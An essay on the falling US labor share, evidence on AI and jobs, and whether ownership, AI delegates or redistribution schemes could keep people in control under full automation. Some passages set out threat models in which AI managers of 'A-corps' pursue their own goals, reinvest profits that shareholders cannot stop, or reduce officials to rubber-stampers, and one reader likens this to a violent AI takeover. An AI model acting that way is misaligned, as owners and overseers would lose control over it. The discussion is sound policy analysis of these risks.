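*Gradual Disempowerment* describes the US labor share as stable at about 60% for over a century, but a widely used official series shows a large fall. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, charts the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for nonfarm business, which drop from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026. The share fell to 52.9% the next quarter (52.8% after revision), the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

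Part of the disagreement comes from what each measure covers. The bureau's series covers about 76% of GDP and leaves out farms, general government, nonprofits and households. Governments make no profit, so pay accounts for most of their measured output, and including them raises the labor share. Figures of about 60% usually cover the whole economy and count part of self-employment income as pay.

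Workers' share of US income is lower when only employees' pay and benefits are counted. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that this compensation fell below half of gross domestic income, and that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 when it did.

The claim of stability fits the twentieth century much better than the twenty-first. The bureau's series stayed roughly between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until the early 2000s, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), a report on a speech by US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr. It was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026), and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. Most of the fall therefore came well before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

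Economists have proposed several causes, which could all have contributed:

- **Measurement.** The bureau assumes that self-employed people earn as much per hour as employees. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, attributed about a third of the fall up to then to this method.
- **Cheaper machines.** Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, attributed roughly half of a worldwide fall to the falling price of equipment and other investment goods.
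- **Dominant firms.** Autor and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, found that sales had moved towards very profitable firms that pay out a small share of their income as wages.
- **Weaker workers.** Stansbury and Summers (2020), in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*, blamed the decline of unions and greater pressure from shareholders to cut labor costs.

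Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the recent productivity gains behind the growing gap between pay and profits also largely predate AI. In an interview for *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), he attributed them to a decade of older automation, capital spending and tighter cost control. He does not think workers' share of income has to stop falling at 50%.

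Inflation explains much of the latest drop in the labor share. The share falls whenever the price of output rises faster than the labor cost of producing it. In the second quarter of 2026, labor costs per unit of output rose at an annual rate of 1.3%, while the price of that output rose at 7.0%. That gap accounts for nearly all of the fall from 53.7% to 52.9%. Output per hour grew at a rate of only 1.4%, so a sudden wave of automation probably didn't cause that quarter's drop.

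The labor share, which Phillips calls a barometer of who has the upper hand between labor and capital, is not a very good measure of bargaining power. It measures what employers pay, whereas bargaining power depends on what they would lose if workers left. A software company with enormous profits lowers the national labor share even if its engineers could cripple it by quitting. The share can also hold up while ordinary workers lose ground, because executives' salaries count as labor income. And if a cheap replacement for a group of workers appeared, their bargaining power would collapse before their pay changed. A long fall in the labor share does show that people get less of the economy's income through work, which is a form of relative disempowerment unless they own enough capital to make up for it. Showing that they have lost bargaining power takes other evidence, such as whether strikes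 still win concessions and how much it costs to replace the strikers.

### Robots, AI and jobs

The best-known evidence that machines can displace workers comes from industrial robots. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared local labor markets across the US between 1990 and 2007. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its initial mix of industries and how quickly those industries had adopted robots in Europe, so that local American conditions would not distort the result. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

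Automation doesn't have to reduce overall demand for labor if the economy creates enough new tasks for people. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that between 1947 and 1987, automation reduced US labor demand by 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47%. Over the next thirty years, the loss grew to 0.70% a year while the gain shrank to 0.35%. The estimated balance therefore shifted against workers decades before generative AI. However, they inferred both effects mainly from changes in each industry's labor share, so some of the effect they attribute to automation could have had other causes.

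The most prominent evidence that generative AI is displacing workers concerns the young. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, a large payroll company, to compare jobs with more and less exposure to AI within the same firms. This rules out explanations such as a whole firm having a bad year. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. For example, if a firm's least exposed jobs for young people grew by 5%, its most exposed ones would have shrunk by about 9%. Older workers in the same occupations had no similar decline in employment, and pay changed little.

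Young workers may have lost bargaining power even though their pay was not cut, because a firm can stop hiring beginners without cutting anyone's wages. But other causes also fit the timing. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Comparing jobs within a firm removes these influences only if they affected all its jobs equally, and a company that hired too many people may well cut junior programmers first.

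Other studies find little harm. *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026) cites work by Aghion and colleagues (2025) in which firms that adopted AI tended to employ more people afterwards, even in occupations that looked easy to replace. This could partly be because growing firms adopt AI sooner, or because adopters take business from rivals that then cut jobs.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard avoided some of these problems in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations and linked the answers to official records of hours and earnings. They compared workers whose employers encouraged the use of AI chatbots with workers whose employers did not. They found no significant effect on hours or earnings and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users saved about 3% of their working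 time, and only 3% to 7% of their productivity gains turned into higher earnings. The surveys ended in 2024, so these results apply to chatbots that helped people with their work, not to systems that could do whole jobs.

Luduvice and Pinheiro tried to measure AI's effect on the whole US economy. They treated AI hardware as a separate kind of capital and estimated its quality-adjusted value at $15 billion in 2018 and $625 billion in 2024. They then estimated how easily it could replace a combination of skilled workers and ordinary equipment. The elasticity of substitution was about 0.89, which makes the two complements, but only just, because a value above 1 would make them substitutes.

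That estimate is evidence against AI having already replaced skilled workers on a large scale. It is much weaker evidence about the future, because AI capital was still worth less than 5% as much as the country's buildings and other structures, and the elasticity could change as the technology improves. An economist studying steam engines and horses in 1900 would probably have found that they were complements too.

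According to Reuters, Barr said in his November 2026 speech that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far and that there was some evidence AI was adding jobs. He also saw signs that AI was already replacing workers, especially younger and less experienced ones, in some sectors.

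## Could ownership, spending, AI delegates or public policy keep people in control?

If people could no longer earn a living by working, they would still have their property, their spending and their votes. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect most people to do very well on these. Even if wages fell below subsistence, they argue, a vastly larger economy could pay people far more in investment income, rents, pensions and welfare payments. (The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible, so they are not neutral.)

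### Living on what people own

Barnett and colleagues compare this future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens can retire at 50 on pensions of at least $5,700 a month. In the comparison, robots fill the migrants' role. They calculate that if US output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year. They think even a small amount of capital would probably pay for a comfortable life. People who own nothing would depend on the welfare state, which has grown from less than 10% of GDP in the early twentieth century to 15–35% in developed countries today. They take this growth as evidence that the rich can't simply block redistribution.

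Qatar's citizens live well because the emir who rules the country shares its gas income. That is a good precedent for people living comfortably, but a poor one for them keeping control. The welfare state grew while most voters worked, so its growth can't show what would happen once nobody did. Barnett and colleagues are confident mainly about citizens of rich democracies, but most people live elsewhere.

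Many people in rich democracies also own very little. According to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), about 25% of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% owned no stock in 2022. The US Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded stock, where 0 means that everyone has the same amount and 1 means that one person has everything. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, which don't help build robots or data centers.

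In the past, when the rich accumulated capital, the return on it fell and wages rose, which limited inequality. Extra capital was less useful without more workers, just as a third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands. Once robots can do the work, extra capital stays useful and its owners' share of income keeps growing. Trammell and Patel expect the gap between owners to widen as well, because the rich save more and can invest in fast-growing private companies. Such companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. Without heavy redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were richest when full automation arrived, or to their heirs.

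In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share of income could rise a great deal, perhaps to 70%, but thinks it would reach 100% only under extreme assumptions. Unless machines can replace people perfectly, reaching 100% would require capital to keep growing forever, so it would have to keep earning enough to reward savers and cover its loss of value. Fast progress makes that harder because machines become obsolete sooner. If savers want a 4% annual return and a robot loses 10% of its value each year, the robot has to earn 14% of its price annually. If better models cut its value by 40% a year, it has to earn 44%.

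This is a good reason to expect a long period in which workers can still bargain by withholding their labor. It is less reassuring about inequality, because most people could fall far behind well before all income went to the owners of capital.

### Would the owners stay in charge?

Trammell and Patel describe a future in which a few people own almost everything. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that even those people could lose their position. Like Duvenaud, he cites the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital before the Industrial Revolution but became relatively unimportant within 100 to 200 years.

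Millidge attributes this partly to the growth coming from factories and railways, which were mostly new ventures that landowners could not easily buy into. Investors today have the same problem, because no fund holds a share of every start-up. Nor can investors tell in advance what a new venture is worth, so its founders keep some of the gains. These losses compound. If the original owners kept 99% of the total in each round of growth, they would still have about 90% after ten rounds, but if they kept half, they would have about 0.1%.

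The calculation assumes that nothing flows back to the original owners. The comparison has a larger problem, because the aristocrats lost out to industrialists, who were people and could own factories, while AI systems can't legally own anything at present. Whatever today's owners lost would therefore go to other humans. One reader of Millidge's post objected that owners with well-aligned AI would be like aristocrats who had a matching share of the industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them, which no aristocrat had.

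For every human to lose control, AI systems would have to own property themselves, or owners would have to lose their say over what they own. Millidge thinks the second could happen long before the first, since managers already know far more about a company than its shareholders do. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a legal form called the "A-corp", which humans would have to own but AI systems would run. The owner would give an AI manager a digital certificate that lets it sign contracts and spend the company's money. Arbel and colleagues want A-corps so that courts can hold someone responsible for harm, but they also expect competition to favor A-corps with coherent goals, which would generally be the AI managers' own. Humans could therefore own every share of an A-corp without deciding what it does.

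Spreading share ownership more widely would help if the danger is that a small human elite controls the economy, but it would do little if shares no longer gave anyone control.

### Do companies need human customers?

Firms can sell to one another, as in Critch's production web, which partly answers the common objection that companies can't leave ordinary people behind because they need customers. Suppose output grows from 100 to 1,000 while human consumption grows from 70 to 100. (Consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP today, according to *Gradual Disempowerment*.) The other 900 consists of chips, robots and power plants that AI-run firms build and sell to one another to expand production. People consume 43% more, but their share of demand falls from 70% to 10%. Boycotts also lose most of their power, except against firms that still sell mainly to people.

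Whether people have lost control of the economy depends on who owns the 900. If it belongs to ordinary shareholders who can turn it into cash at any time, then people have a low share of demand because they choose to save a lot. If it belongs to a few families, those families direct the economy. If AI managers reinvest the profits every year and shareholders can't stop them, no human directs it. The output and spending figures would be the same in all three cases. A better test would be whether shareholders who voted for a large dividend actually received it.

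### AI delegates

People who can't keep up with an AI economy could have AI systems act for them. These AI delegates might invest a person's savings, negotiate contracts or lobby a government. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests delegates as one remedy. Tom Davidson, who studies AI risk, thinks delegates would solve most of the economic problem.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson points out that income has to go to someone. If AI systems earn no wages, all of it goes to human owners of capital. If they do earn wages, firms can copy them until those wages barely cover the cost of running them. If their wages stay high anyway, governments can tax them at more than 50% and give people the money. Competition doesn't force owners to give up their property, because they can let an AI system make money unsupervised and keep the proceeds.

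Davidson concedes that most people could lose out badly, but he thinks power would then end up with a few humans, unless AI was misaligned. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He argues that the leaders of a few countries and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and that there would be few enough of these leaders to strike a deal.

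Kulveit replied that this depends on whom the AI is aligned to. Companies and governments will want AI that serves the institution, and the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they control it. In his example of the US government, officials would end up rubber-stamping the AI systems' decisions if the systems served the state as a whole, and the republic would become a dictatorship if they served the president personally. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. That question seems fair for a president or a chief executive, but much weaker for an ordinary citizen or shareholder, who can't change those goals.

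Kulveit also pointed to Britain, where the tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name although the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. AI-run institutions could likewise collect income in the name of people who no longer control it. Another reader answered that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and James II was deposed. On that view, the closer parallel is a violent AI takeover.

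Another reply was that people don't have equal access to investments. Most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, however good the advice they received. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) reports that both companies were getting closer to a stock market listing by October 2026. Listings would let ordinary savers buy shares, but only after earlier investors had gained from years of growth. Another participant noted that the legal restrictions on buying shares exclude AI systems at least as firmly as people, so they favor rich humans more than machines.

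The exchange about property rights matters most for ordinary owners. Kulveit argued that people who live on investments depend more heavily on the state to protect what they own. Davidson replied that property already depends entirely on the state. That is true, but a worker who loses her savings can start saving again next month, while a person with no wage may go hungry.

AI delegates can't do much for people who start with nothing. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarizes an argument from the blog No Set Gauge that if everyone had equally good AI advisers, everyone would earn the same return, and today's inequality would last forever. Someone with a thousandth of a neighbor's wealth would always have a thousandth of it. In bargaining, too, delegates only help people use the leverage they already have. A delegate could find a laid-off accountant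 the best offer available, but it couldn't make an employer need an accountant.

### Redistribution and the state's leverage

People without property would therefore need help from governments or from AI companies. The main proposals differ in where the money comes from and how they could fail:

| Remedy | How it works | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | The state pays everyone a regular sum | Taxpayers, and increasingly the owners of AI | A government can cut the payments |
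| Windfall clause | An AI company promises in advance to give away part of any enormous future profits | The company's shareholders | Companies have to volunteer |
| Capital tax | The state taxes wealth or investment income | Mostly the rich | Investors can move their money abroad |
| Tax on AI use | The state adds a charge to the price of AI services | AI companies and their customers | It can miss trade between AI-run firms |
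| Public shares in AI companies | A public fund holds stock and pays out part of its value | Existing shareholders, or taxpayers if the state buys the stock | The state profits from the companies it regulates |
| Public compute | The state owns data centers and gives everyone some of their capacity | Taxpayers | Whoever runs the data centers can cut people off |

*Gradual Disempowerment* warns that a government that lives on AI income and hands out the proceeds gains economic leverage over its people. This warning applies to most of these proposals. Redistribution would then solve the economic problem by making people rely more on a government that has less reason to listen to them, as in a rentier state.

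Universal basic income is the most exposed to this problem. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded state fund since 1982. In 2016, the governor vetoed about half of the payment, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017. Most Alaskans had other income, but if they had depended entirely on the dividend, the threat of a cut would have given the governor great power over them.

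To reduce that power, Davidson suggests that the government could use AI taxes to give everyone a one-time lump sum, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that the legislature would not have to renew every year. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) mentions a similar idea, a "universal grant of basic capital". Trammell and Patel also favor redistributing capital itself because it spreads power as well as income. A state could still seize these holdings, but that would be a more drastic step than cutting a budget.

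Raising the money would be difficult. Trammell and Patel want a steeply progressive tax on capital and think it would have to be global. Suppose investors hold equal amounts in two countries and, when one raises its tax, put all their new money into the other. At a return of 5% a year, they would hold twice as much in the low-tax country after about a decade. At 100%, which might be possible under full automation, this would take a year. Albrecht objects that taxing capital hurts workers as long as labor still matters, and that the features of AI that Trammell and Patel stress make this worse. His objection would weaken as machines replaced people, but by then capital could move abroad much faster, so there may be no good time to introduce the tax. Land and other natural resources can't move abroad, but they earn only about 5% of world income, which limits what a tax on them could raise.

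In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose taxing AI use instead. Companies often charge for AI by the token, a small chunk of text, and a 10% tax would add 10 cents to every dollar billed. Cloud providers, whose computers run the models, would check that AI companies reported their sales honestly. The money would go to the country where people used the AI, so countries without AI companies would get some of it, which few of the other remedies offer. The tax would apply only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment, so in the example economy it would reach at most the 100 that people consume and miss the other 900. Irwin and colleagues designed it for the period when humans are still the main consumers, and it would raise relatively little after that.

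Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in June 2026, would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock and equal to half of their equity. A public fund would hold the stock and pay out 5% of its value each year. Fortune (2026) reports that the tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, and that Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion and to pay every American about $1,000 a year. That would be a useful supplement to wages but a poor replacement for them. To pay each person $20,000 a year at the same 5% rate, the fund would have to be worth about $140 trillion.

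The bill would also give the government votes and board seats in the companies, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). Unlike the cash remedies, this could let citizens use their government to influence what AI companies do, as well as collect some of the profits. It would also concentrate a lot of power. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee the fund, so one government would regulate the companies, vote their shares and control payments to the public. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* warns of perverse incentives once the government has board seats.

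President Trump has discussed a milder version, in which companies would offer the government stakes voluntarily. Even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that the government would then profit from helping the company grow. Neither idea had made much progress by the autumn. Sanders's bill was still only a proposal. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies or shareholders could challenge its constitutionality if it became law. As of July, nobody had published details of Trump's talks.

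Two other ideas would rely less on a government's yearly budget. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, suggested in 2024 that everyone could receive a share of computing capacity to use, sell or donate. This would give people something productive to own, but the chips would sit in someone else's data center. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause in 2020. A company would sign it before anyone knew who would win the AI race, when the promise costs little. It would owe money only if its profits reached something like 1% of world output, which is now more than $1 trillion a year. This would give the state less leverage, but it would give more to the company or whichever foundation handed out the money.

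All of these remedies work better if citizens keep some leverage over whoever pays them. Trammell and Patel think they could, because power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them. A laid-off worker who could release an engineered virus would have leverage, though nobody should want to live in a society that depended on such threats. Trammell and Patel hope for a milder source of power and compare it to physical fitness, which people once got from their work and now have to get from a gym. They admit that designing the political equivalent would take "some imagination".
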